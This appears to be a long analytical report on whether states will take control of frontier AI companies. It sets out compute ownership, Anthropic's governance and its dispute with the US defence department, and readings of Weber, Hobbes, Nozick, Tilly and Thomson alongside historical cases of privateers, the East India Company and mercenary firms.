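# The State's Monopoly on Legitimate Force and Private Control of Frontier AI

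## Frontier AI firms and the question of who controls them

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force, meaning that it successfully claims to be the only source of the right to use physical force in its territory. Some writers now apply this idea to artificial intelligence. They argue that the most capable AI systems are, or will soon be, a power comparable to a state's armed force, that no state can leave such a power in private hands, and that the companies building these systems will therefore come under state control. Others doubt that AI is that kind of power, that a state could keep control of it, or that a state should. The dispute concerns a handful of companies, most of them American, and is hard to follow without some idea of what they own, rent and decide.

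### Models, weights and data centres

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. "General-purpose" means a single model can write software, summarise a contract and look for security flaws in a network.

The main product of training an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. At first the weights produce nonsense. The developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training rewards useful answers and teaches the model to decline certain requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can then run the model without the people who trained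 it.

Computing power, or "compute", is the expensive part. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers spread it over many chips, which constantly exchange results and have to sit close together. The research group Epoch AI tracks how much of this hardware each developer uses. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the clearest series for OpenAI: about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The last figure is enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million American homes. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's capacity went to research and training, and the other half went to inference, which means running finished models for its roughly one billion users.

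Someone who obtained a model's weights could run a few copies on a small fraction of this hardware. Serving a billion people would take far more of it, as would training the successor that will make the copied model obsolete.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity for the five leading developers at the end of 2025. The unit is the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The comparison between chips is based on their peak specifications, so the estimates are only a rough guide to the work the chips do in practice.

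| Developer | Compute in use, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent's |
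| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Largely its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they depend on. Most of it belongs to the "hyperscalers", the companies with the most data centre capacity: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI puts their combined share of the world's AI compute at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. All the hyperscalers except Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet.

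Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much suitable hardware is therefore outside the leading labs, though most of it belongs to the same few owners.

Anthropic's finances show how dependent it has become on its computing suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the company must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves some of the capacity unused. It also rents capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct rival, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. All these suppliers depend on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, whose position NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists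 among the vulnerabilities that Anthropic disclosed to investors. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a state can control a technology.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of larger corporations. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its share offering raised about $93.5 billion, and Anthropic (2026) reported a further $26.0 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC and three other chip companies.

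Buying shares in Anthropic gives an investor little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google hold 14.7% and 13.7% of the company's stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, but their class of shares carries almost no voting rights.

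### What the holder of a model decides

The first decision is whether to train a model and how soon to move on to the next. Companies currently make this decision themselves, taking into account what their competitors are doing. For example, thezvi infers from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is fit to release and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit. It gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that withholds a model as too dangerous for general sale has already accepted the central premise behind state control.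 That goes a little too far, since a company can think a product dangerous and still think itself the right party to keep it. But withholding the model does make it harder for the company to say that the matter is purely commercial.

The holder also decides which uses to refuse. It can write a refusal into a contract, train it into the model, or do both. Two of the uses Anthropic refuses are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

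A developer also decides whether to make a model open-weight, which means publishing its weights for anyone to download. Publication gives up nearly all the developer's other decisions at once. It can no longer choose its users, enforce a refusal or withdraw the model, because copies are on machines it does not control. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable open-weight models. Whether any state can keep the capability to itself will depend heavily on how far such models trail the frontier.

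### Ownership, custody and the right to decide

Ownership is legal title to a company, a model or a machine. Custody is possession of a working copy of the weights on hardware that one controls. Decision rights are the power to decide who may use the model and for what. With frontier AI, different parties often hold these, whereas one person holds all three for a rifle in a cupboard.

If an office of the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wants to use one of OpenAI's GPT models to sort maintenance records, it can rent the model from Amazon. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that OpenAI models on its Bedrock service were approved for defence work up to Impact Level 5, which covers the department's most sensitive unclassified data (AWS, 2026). The service runs in GovCloud, a set of Amazon data centres for government agencies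 and other customers with strict security requirements.

In this arrangement, OpenAI owns the model. Amazon owns the chips that hold the running copy of the weights, so it has custody of that copy. The office owns its records and chooses what to ask the model. The rules on use come through the cloud host. According to a guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum, GovCloud customers must accept an end-user licence before they can access a model.

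Enforcing those rules is harder. AWS advertises "zero operator access" for the service, meaning that the people who run it cannot see the customer's work. If OpenAI cannot see the work either, a ban on a particular use depends largely on the customer's good faith, unless OpenAI has trained the model to refuse the request. Such a refusal applies a developer's decision to a government's work, even though the model runs on another company's servers.

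A public dispute in early 2026 turned this specialist question into a political one. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic would not give up its two refusals. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work. Anthropic sued. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court struck down one version of the designation in August and that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another in September, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

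In the September ruling, the judges upheld the designation even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government customers, after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, and that they also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks. By that reasoning, a state can run a model on machines it trusts and still not be satisfied that it controls the model, because the developer's choices are built into the weights.

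Decision rights can also shift without a change in ownership or custody. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, as Fried recounts. For a few weeks the government decided whom Anthropic could serve, although no shares, weights or machines had changed hands. Press reports suggest that AWS had first alerted officials to a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that labs, cloud providers and governments may end up sharing control over release. The details remain disputed, so the episode is weak evidence for a general claim about cloud companies, but a host that can detect a problem and report it to officials clearly does more than rent out computers.

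In the strict sense, nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a firm or its assets. But a state can get much of what it wants by soft nationalisation, which means gaining control over a firm's decisions through rules, contracts, access rights or minority stakes, without taking ownership of the firm.

### Three questions

The claim that frontier AI will pass into state hands combines three questions: whether anyone outside the state can hold this capability, whether states will allow it, and whether they should. People answer these questions in any combination. For example, someone may expect a state takeover and dread it, or favour one but think it is already too late.

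Private companies hold frontier AI capability now. The first question, which concerns technology and cost, is whether they or anyone else could keep it against a determined state. The relevant evidence includes the price of training, the number of places that can make or house the chips, the difficulty of stealing or hiding weights, and the record of earlier attempts to contain a technology. The evidence so far is mixed. Five companies own most of the hardware, and all of them are within reach of American law. But weights can be copied like any other file, and chips can be moved across borders. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers and others shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024 despite US export controls.

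The best evidence of whether states will allow private control is what governments have done, both with older technologies that worried them and with AI firms since AI became valuable to their armed forces. Laws, orders, contracts and court rulings are stronger evidence than speeches. But the historical cases are few, none is a close match, and much of the recent American record comes from a single administration. Based on a pattern about three years long, the Cairo Review predicts that the United States will settle on something like its defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. It regards outright seizure as an option for emergencies.

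No forecast of this kind could show that states *should* take control. That question depends partly on facts, such as how governments and companies have behaved when they held comparable power, and which of them people can vote out, sue or inspect. It also depends on what makes power legitimate, and the two sides of the Anthropic quarrel start from different views of that. Fried presents the department's case as one about authority. On this argument, what counts as an autonomous weapon is a legal and political judgement, and democracies give such judgements to legislatures, courts and commanders, not to a supplier's terms of service. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by seventeen former officials, who argue that if the department can punish a company for any safeguard it dislikes, no company can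 keep a promise to develop its products safely.

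## What the monopoly on legitimate force means

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich during the German revolution of 1918–19, Max Weber defines the state by its distinctive means, physical force (Weber, 1919). He argues that the state cannot be defined by its purpose, because political bodies have taken on almost every task imaginable and no task has ever belonged to them alone. He does not think force is the state's normal or only tool. A tax office, for example, works mostly by letter and sends bailiffs when the letters fail.

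### The definition, word by word

Weber defines a state as a human community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. People who borrow the definition tend to drop parts of it. For example, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), a study of how states and AI companies strengthen and weaken each other, gives it as "the monopoly over the legitimate use of force", which omits the territory and the requirement that the state successfully claim the monopoly.

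*Claims.* The state claims the sole right to decide who may use force. Bank robbers use force but claim no such right. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, points out that anyone could claim the monopoly without becoming a state, and that a state need not be the only claimant. In a civil war, for example, two governments may both claim it.

Weber's definition requires a state to claim the monopoly "successfully," but this must allow for some use of force by others. Nozick cites the philosopher Marshall Cohen's list of groups, including the Mafia and the Ku Klux Klan, that used force inside the United States while it remained a state. Under Nozick's own test, a state announces that it will punish everyone it finds to have used force without its permission, as best it can given cost, feasibility and more important things to do. Weber sets no threshold for success, so a government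 that loses control of one province is hard to classify.

Weber explains "legitimate" in brackets as "considered to be legitimate". He is reporting what people believe, without judging whether they are morally right.

Weber's definition concerns *physical force*, which is narrower than power. An employer who could ruin a town by leaving has power over it, but not physical force. The definition comes from a 1919 lecture, before computer networks existed, so it does not settle whether damage done through them counts.

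*Territory.* The monopoly is local. The French army does not break Germany's monopoly by existing.

Weber then adds that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only to the extent that the state permits it. Many later users of the phrase forget this qualification. The state's monopoly is over the source of the right, so it can allow many others to use force and still hold the monopoly.

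### Three different monopolies

"Monopoly on force" can mean at least three things. An *authorisation monopoly* means the state alone decides who may use force, though others may hold the means of force. *Preponderance* means the state can defeat any armed rival within its territory. *Exclusive possession* means only the state may own or operate a given means of force.

A state can have the sole legal right to authorize force, the strength to defeat every rival, or exclusive possession of a weapon without having the other two. A government may be the only body that can legally authorize force, yet directly command fewer soldiers than a general who has so far obeyed it. An occupying army can defeat every rival in a country whose people still look to a government in exile for permission to fight. Exclusive possession applies to each type of weapon separately, so a state may keep all the tanks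 and let people own pistols.

Weber's definition is mainly about who may authorise force, and the word "successfully" implies that the state must also have some superiority in force. The definition does not require the state to be the sole owner of the means of force, although another passage in the lecture suggests such a requirement. A medieval vassal brought his own equipment to his lord's wars, so the lord's power rested on personal loyalty. Princes gradually took the means of war and administration away from private holders, a process later studied in detail by the sociologist Charles Tilly and the political scientist Janice Thomson. By Weber's day no official personally owned the money he paid out or the weapons he controlled, and Weber calls this separation of officials from ownership essential to the concept of the state.

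Weber's passage is about the state's own staff. A soldier does not own his gun, so he cannot keep it if he falls out with the minister. This does not mean that a farmer may not own a shotgun. The passage fits less well with a government department that rents an AI model running on Amazon's chips, because its staff work with means that neither they nor the state own. In that respect, the department is a little closer to the feudal lord than to Weber's modern state.

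Writers on AI governance easily shift between these meanings. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could limit private firms' development and export of autonomous weapons to preserve its monopoly on force. That policy may be sensible, but a firm that builds such weapons under licence and sells them only to the army does not weaken the state's monopoly on authorising force. The suggestion makes sense only if "monopoly" means preponderance or exclusive possession, and those require different evidence.

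Five cases show how far apart the meanings are.

| Case | Authorisation monopoly | Preponderance | Exclusive possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed gun owner | Intact | Intact | Broken for firearms |
| Private guard | Intact while the guard keeps to the powers the law gives | Intact | Broken for any weapon the guard's firm owns |
| Citizen acting in self-defence | Intact | Intact | Intact with bare hands, broken with the citizen's own gun |
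| Private tank | Intact if the state permits it | Intact for one tank, doubtful for several hundred | Broken for tanks |
| Private nuclear bomb | Intact on paper at most | Probably broken | Broken for nuclear weapons |

The gun owner is the easiest case. Nozick notes that a state can give permission through a general rule rather than person by person. Private arms have long existed alongside strong rulers. Hobbes observes in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man arms himself for a journey and locks his chests at home, although he knows there are laws and armed officers to avenge any injury.

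Nozick describes two ways to break the state's monopoly on authorising force. One is to use force without the state's permission. The other is to set oneself up as a rival authority on who may use force, which a person or group can do without using force themselves. A security firm would be a rival authority if it held its own trials of shoplifters and announced which of them its guards could lock up. Nozick doubts that any state would leave a sizeable group of such rivals unpunished.

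The US government's complaint against Anthropic, which Fried presents as one about authority, partly makes this charge. But a company that declines to help with autonomous weapons limits the means available to the state without telling anyone else whether they may use force. The government can still authorise the weapon and look for another supplier. The refusal may matter a great deal if no other supplier is good enough, but a complaint about lost means is different from one about authority.

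Nozick and Weber differ on where the right to self-defence comes from. Nozick follows John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, in holding that people may defend themselves before any state exists, and he treats immediate self-defence as an exception to the state's monopoly. On Weber's account, self-defence is legitimate because the state permits it. In practice the difference is small, because a court decides afterwards whether the act was self-defence.

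A state can let a collector keep a tank. If he misuses it, the police call in the army. Several hundred tanks with crews, fuel, ammunition and a commander are themselves an army, even if every tank is licensed. A state that looked only at its licences could miss this change in the balance of force.

The owner of a nuclear bomb could not govern the country or beat its army in a long war. He could destroy a city, though, and a government that expects to lose a city may never start the fight. Preponderance therefore requires the state to be able to defeat any rival with losses it is willing to accept. Licensing the bomb would not help much, because the owner hardly needs the state's permission if the state dares not withdraw it. In this case, losing preponderance also weakens the authorisation monopoly. The argument that states cannot tolerate private frontier AI requires it to resemble the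 bomb, or at least the tank army, because a licence would be enough if it were more like the pistol.

### Hobbes: a power able to overawe everyone

Weber says what the monopoly is and not why anyone should want it. Hobbes argues that peace is impossible without something like it, in roughly these steps:

1. People are equal in the respect that counts. The weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining forces with others.
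2. Equals hope for the same things, including things that only one of them can have.
3. Nobody can be sure what a neighbour intends. The safest course is to act first, and to go on mastering others until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a danger. Hobbes calls this "anticipation", and it drives even people who would be content with what they have.
4. Promises do not solve the problem, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words".
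5. Small alliances do not solve it, because a few extra men on one side tip the balance and invite an attack. A large crowd does no better if everyone in it follows his own judgement.
6. So everyone must agree with everyone else to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, with enough power to keep them all in awe.

Hobbes defines war as any period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. In such a period, nobody bothers to farm or build. The sovereign's strength is meant to supply the missing assurance. People can keep their swords as long as none of them could hope to defeat the sovereign.

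Hobbes therefore wants a preponderance of strength and a single final judge of disputes. In Part II of *Leviathan* he writes that a sovereign who hands over the right to make war or raise soldiers acts against his duty, because whoever deserts the means deserts the ends. He also denies that any fixed number of people guarantees security, because the strength needed depends on the enemy. By that reasoning, a state that was strong enough last year may no longer be if someone inside its borders has acquired a new weapon.

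But if it is reasonable to fear anyone strong enough to endanger you, it is reasonable to fear the sovereign most of all. Nozick asks what counterweights there would be to a private protection agency that turned to plunder, and then asks the same about a state. He thinks we should work out how much people could achieve by voluntary arrangements before deciding whether a state would be worse than the problems it is meant to solve. Hobbes can reply that nothing is worse than a war of everyone against everyone, but this is an empirical claim, and someone who has lived under a murderous government might dispute it.

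Hobbes also makes a concession that weakens his own argument. Kings have no common power above them, and he compares them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Yet he grants that this does not produce the misery that individuals suffer without law, because kings protect their subjects' work. If a few armed powers can live in mutual fear without making life unbearable, the case for a single power inside a country must rest on more than fear between equals, such as how many people could start a fight or how easily one could kill another.

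### Nozick: forbid, then compensate

The American philosopher Robert Nozick wanted to show that a monopoly on force could arise without a general agreement and without violating anybody's rights. He starts from people who have no state and may punish those who wrong them. Because each person judges his own case, he exaggerates the harm done to him and punishes too harshly, which starts feuds. People therefore band together to protect one another, and later pay agencies to protect them.

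Protection agencies will sometimes take opposite sides in a dispute. One may defeat the other and take its customers. Each may win near its own base, so that customers either move closer to their agency or switch to the one nearby. Or the two may tire of fighting and set up a shared court of appeal. In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system. Other markets keep several competitors, but the value of protection depends on how strong an agency is relative to its rivals, so few people will stay with one that loses.

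A few independents still insist on judging and punishing for themselves, and the agency's clients worry that they will punish the wrong person. Nozick holds that anyone may resist a method of justice that is unreliable or has not been shown to be reliable. The agency claims no special right beyond this one, but it alone is strong enough to act on its own opinion of other people's methods. Nozick calls the result a "de facto monopoly", in which the agency's control over who may punish comes from its superior strength.

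The ban may hurt independents who would never have harmed anyone. Nozick therefore adds a principle of compensation, under which anyone who forbids people to do something that only *might* harm others must compensate them for any disadvantage this causes. His example is a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Those who impose it for their own safety must pay the difference between a person's taxi fares and what he would have spent on a car. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them against the agency's clients, at a reduced price if they are poor. Nozick concludes that an agency that does this is a minimal state, because it has a monopoly and offers protection to everyone it restrains.

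Nozick limits the principle by denying that a manufacturer deserves compensation for giving up an especially dangerous process if he has other profitable lines of work. An AI company might well be in the same position if a state stopped it from building one risky system. Nozick's argument supports only that ban, not a state takeover of the system.

The most damaging objection is that Nozick protects rights by different rules in different arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes two such rules. A property rule forbids others to take what is yours without your consent, whatever they offer, while a liability rule lets them take it as long as they make good your loss. Nozick's case for the monopoly depends on the liability rule, because the agency overrides the independents first and compensates them afterwards. When he later attacks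 the redistribution of wealth, he relies on the property rule. If he applied the property rule throughout, the agency would have no right to restrain a peaceful rival without its consent.

Even if the monopoly is justified at the start, something has to prevent the state from abusing it. Nozick's minimal state has customers and executives but no elections or legislature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that competition cannot prevent abuse either, because a state with enough competition to do so would no longer be a state. The economist Murray Rothbard, whose anarchism Nozick was trying to answer, preferred competition without a state.

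### Legitimacy and effective control

The occupying army described earlier has effective control without legitimacy. It can shoot anyone who breaks its rules on firearms, but the residents do not believe it has any right to make those rules.

Weber lists three grounds on which people accept a ruler's authority: custom so old that nobody questions it, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and belief in the validity of laws and the offices they create. He adds that people obey from fear and hope of reward too, so obedience alone does not show that they think the ruler is legitimate.

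A ruler benefits a good deal when citizens believe they have a duty to the state. Nozick notes that such citizens pay its taxes and fight its battles partly of their own accord, while an agency that openly plundered people could expect no such help. A government that relies on superior force alone has to send soldiers, or credibly threaten to, wherever it wants something done.

Weber deliberately leaves aside whether people are right to believe in their rulers. He says that the leaders who had just taken power in Germany base their legitimacy on the will of the governed, "no matter with what right". Hobbes and Nozick do address that question, and they disagree sharply. Hobbes holds that a victor who spares the defeated on condition that they obey him is as much a sovereign as one the people chose. Nozick seems to require that a state come about by steps that violate nobody's rights. The Stanford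 Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this requirement on rulers who seize a state built on murder and plunder, then reform and respect everyone's rights. It seems odd to condemn their government for its origins alone.

Having enough police to enter an AI company's offices does not give a state the right to do so. Where obedience rests on law, officials also need a legal basis that people accept, which helps explain why the dispute over Anthropic went to court.

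### From a definition to a prediction

Weber describes states and does not predict what they will tolerate. Suppose a company acquires a weapon that rivals the army's, the government does nothing, and in time the company decides who may use force. This would not contradict Weber's definition, under which the old state would no longer be a state, or would be much less of one than before.

Some writers, including the economics blogger Noah Smith, use Max Weber's idea to argue about the future of AI firms. To get a prediction from it, they have to add several premises. The AI capability must be a means of force, or close enough to one. Leaving it in private hands must threaten the state's superiority in force or its control over who uses force, since states tolerate some private possession of the means of force every day. Officials must notice the threat in time. They must also prefer taking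 control to less drastic measures, such as licensing or inspection, which might protect the state equally well. Finally, they must be able to take control before the company is strong enough to resist, without more expense or harm than they will accept.

Hobbes comes closest to explaining why a state would act against a powerful company. A government that cannot be sure what the company intends has the same reason to act first as a person who fears his neighbours. But Hobbes is describing what a prudent person would do, and governments can be slow, divided or dependent on the company they fear. Nozick's state punishes unauthorised force only as far as cost, feasibility and its other business allow, so it can leave some challengers alone and still be a state. It is therefore more defensible to say that states will usually try to stop private control of frontier AI, if they see it as a threat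 and are able to act, than to say that they cannot tolerate it. The more defensible claim depends more on history than on Weber.

Anyone making the forecast also needs to say beforehand what sort of control would count, and by when. Otherwise no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. The forecaster could say that an AI company the government left alone did not yet have powerful enough models, or could count a modest licensing law as the takeover.

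## Private armies, privateers and contractors

Before European rulers had a monopoly on force, they spent centuries hiring armies from contractors, licensing private ships to raid their enemies' trade and letting merchant companies fight wars in Asia. They did this openly and often at a profit. Anyone who predicts that states will refuse to leave a decisive weapon in private hands has to explain why these rulers tolerated private force for so long and later stopped.

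### How rulers took over the business of war

Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that Europe's early modern rulers acted much like racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. Rulers had the advantage of legitimacy, and they taxed their subjects to pay for defence against enemies whom the rulers' own wars had often provoked.

Tilly divided the work of rulers into four activities: war making (defeating rivals abroad), state making (defeating rivals at home), protection (fending off their supporters' enemies) and extraction (raising the money for the other three). Each activity supported the others. War required taxes, and taxes required officials. Officials backed by soldiers could disarm the local lords, which made the territory easier to tax for the next war.

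Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, reads the essay as saying that the people who turned feudal kingdoms into states were only trying to fight effectively against dangerous competitors, and that the monopoly on violence was a by-product. If that is right, a state can absorb private force without opposing it on principle.

In his later *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly gave private contractors a larger part. From roughly 1400 to 1700, most rulers fought with mercenaries and borrowed from independent financiers. Between about 1700 and 1850, they built large forces from their own populations and ran them through their own officials. How rulers raised these forces depended on local resources. Dutch rulers could pay for them with money from rich trading cities, while Russian rulers had few such cities and had to take soldiers and supplies from the countryside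 by force. France and England could draw on both money and men, and their kind of state was the hardest to beat.

In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson examines six centuries of violence beyond states' own borders. She asks, among other things, why coercion is no longer a commodity on the international market. A 2006 review of the book on the blog Posthegemony describes mercenaries as widespread in Europe's eighteenth-century armies. Until about 1900, states were by no means the only legitimate source of international force, according to another review, Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005).

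Thomson argues that states gave up private violence abroad, which had benefited strong and weak states alike, because rulers could not control what they had authorised. Mercenaries dragged their home countries into other states' conflicts, privateers turned to piracy, and trading companies fought each other while their governments were at peace. A ruler could disown a raid that went badly, but other rulers could also disown raids against him. Governments gradually came to hold one another responsible for violence that started on their territory, which gave each of them a reason to stop it. The US Neutrality Act of 1794, an early example, made it a crime to fit out a private military expedition against a country at peace with the United States.

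Tilly and Thomson agree that nobody planned the monopoly, but they differ on what caused it. Tilly attributes it to military competition, which ruined rulers who could not tax and organise their own populations. Thomson puts more weight on the rules that rulers worked out among themselves, because one state might have gained by continuing to use private violence after its rivals had stopped. Some historians think both accounts neglect trade. Plunder made commercial sense when rival companies held monopolies on whole regions, but much less once merchants traded freely between empires and navies escorted their ships.

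Each explanation suggests a different trigger for state control today. On Tilly's account, a government would absorb a private capability when owning it became the better way to win wars. On Thomson's, a government might act because foreign governments blamed it for the actions of a company on its soil, even if the company didn't threaten it.

### Privateers

A letter of marque was a government licence for a private ship to capture enemy vessels in wartime. The owner equipped the ship at his own expense and usually posted a bond for good behaviour. When the crew took a merchant ship, they brought it into port, where a prize court decided whether the capture was lawful. If it was, they sold the ship and cargo and divided the money, sometimes with a share for the crown. Pirates did much the same without a licence or a court's ruling. Under privateering, the state therefore kept its monopoly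 on authorising force, although the ships and guns were private.

Privateers gave the state a second fleet that it did not have to build. The United States entered the War of 1812 with fewer than twenty seagoing warships, and President Madison issued more than 500 letters of marque during the war, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. British merchants lost ships to these privateers at little expense to the US Treasury.

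When peace came, privateers were supposed to return to ordinary trade, but KSL notes that many turned to piracy instead. Even in wartime, they competed with the navy for sailors, and when they seized neutral ships by mistake, diplomats had to deal with the complaints.

The main European powers abolished privateering in the Declaration of Paris of 1856, at the end of the Crimean War. Britain accepted a rule it had long resisted, that a neutral ship protects enemy goods on board unless they are war supplies. In return, the other powers agreed to give up privateering, which threatened Britain most because it had the most merchant ships. The United States refused to sign. Its secretary of state, William Marcy, argued that the ban favoured countries with large navies, and he offered to accept it only if the powers also stopped their navies from seizing private property at sea. In 1861 the Confederacy,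 which had almost no navy, issued letters of marque.

The declaration fits Thomson's account well, since rulers ended the practice by explicit agreement. It is weaker evidence that states object to private force as such, because Britain and France had large navies and needed privateers least, and steam warships were about to make converted merchant ships poor weapons.

### The East India Company

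On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted the East India Company, a group of London merchants, an initial fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II's charter of 1661 added the power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1757 the Company's troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the revenue to pay for more soldiers. Singh and Reuel cite the Company as an early private actor with state-like powers, because it had an army, a system of government and a tax base.

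Around 1803 the Company had about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, according to a figure popularised by the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019). Other counts are lower, some nearer 150,000. Most of the soldiers were Indians, known as sepoys, who served under British officers. The comparison with the British army makes the Company look more threatening to Britain than it was. The army at home was small in 1803 because Britain had just had a year of peace. The Company's troops were months away by sea, on an ocean that the Royal Navy controlled, so British ministers did not have to fear an attack on London.

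By delegating to the East India Company, Britain got an empire that Indian taxpayers largely paid for. The government collected customs duties on the Company's imports, and for a time from 1767 the Company also paid it £400,000 a year. The government could borrow the Company's troops too, as it did for a campaign in Egypt in 1801.

The state took eighty years to gain control of the Company, a slow form of what this report calls soft nationalisation. After the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, Parliament lent it money and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set rules for how it governed Bengal. An act of 1784 put its political and military decisions under a board of ministers. Later acts took away its trading monopolies and finally, in 1833, its trade. By the 1850s the Company had become a branch of government, though private shareholders still owned it and received dividends.

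In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, rebelled. Many believed that the army had greased their new rifle cartridges with cow and pig fat, which offended both Hindus and Muslims, and they had older grievances about pay, overseas service and the Company's seizure of Indian kingdoms. The rebellion spread across much of northern India, and British forces needed more than a year to defeat it. In August 1858, before the fighting was over, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and armed forces to the Crown. Many of the Company's European soldiers protested at being transferred without their consent, and about ten thousand took their discharge.

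The British state finally took over the East India Company's army because the Company had lost control of it. London feared that its contractor was too weak to hold India, which is different from fearing that a private firm is strong enough to defy its own government.

### Contractors and mutineers

Private military companies returned in large numbers after the Cold War. Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005), the standard study of the trade, examines whether states lose control of force when they buy it. She distinguishes three meanings of control. Functional control concerns whether the force can do its job, political control concerns who decides when and how to use it, and social control concerns whether its conduct fits wider values, such as respect for law. A contract can improve one of these and damage another.

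Sierra Leone's government had little functional control in 1995, when rebels were approaching the capital. It hired a South African company, Executive Outcomes, whose few hundred men pushed the rebels back and retook the diamond fields. The company left in January 1997, and in May the country's own army overthrew the president. The hired force had won battles but had not left the government with an army it could trust.

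In strong states, Avant finds that contracting subtly shifts power within the government. In the mid-1990s the US government licensed an American company, MPRI, to train Croatia's army. This let the government influence a war without sending troops, and Congress had less say than it would have had over a deployment. Avant expects capable states to manage the risks of contracting best.

The trade has grown since then. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates used mercenaries in Yemen, Syria and Libya, according to NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher. Syria offered oil and mining rights to companies that retook land from terrorists. One such company, the Russian firm Evro Polis, hired the Wagner Group to capture oil fields from Islamic State.

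Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin catering contracts, created Wagner. Russian law forbids mercenary activity, which for a while let Moscow deny any link to the group in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wagner also supplied infantry. In early 2023, the US government estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 personnel in Ukraine, most of them convicts whom Prigozhin had recruited from prisons.

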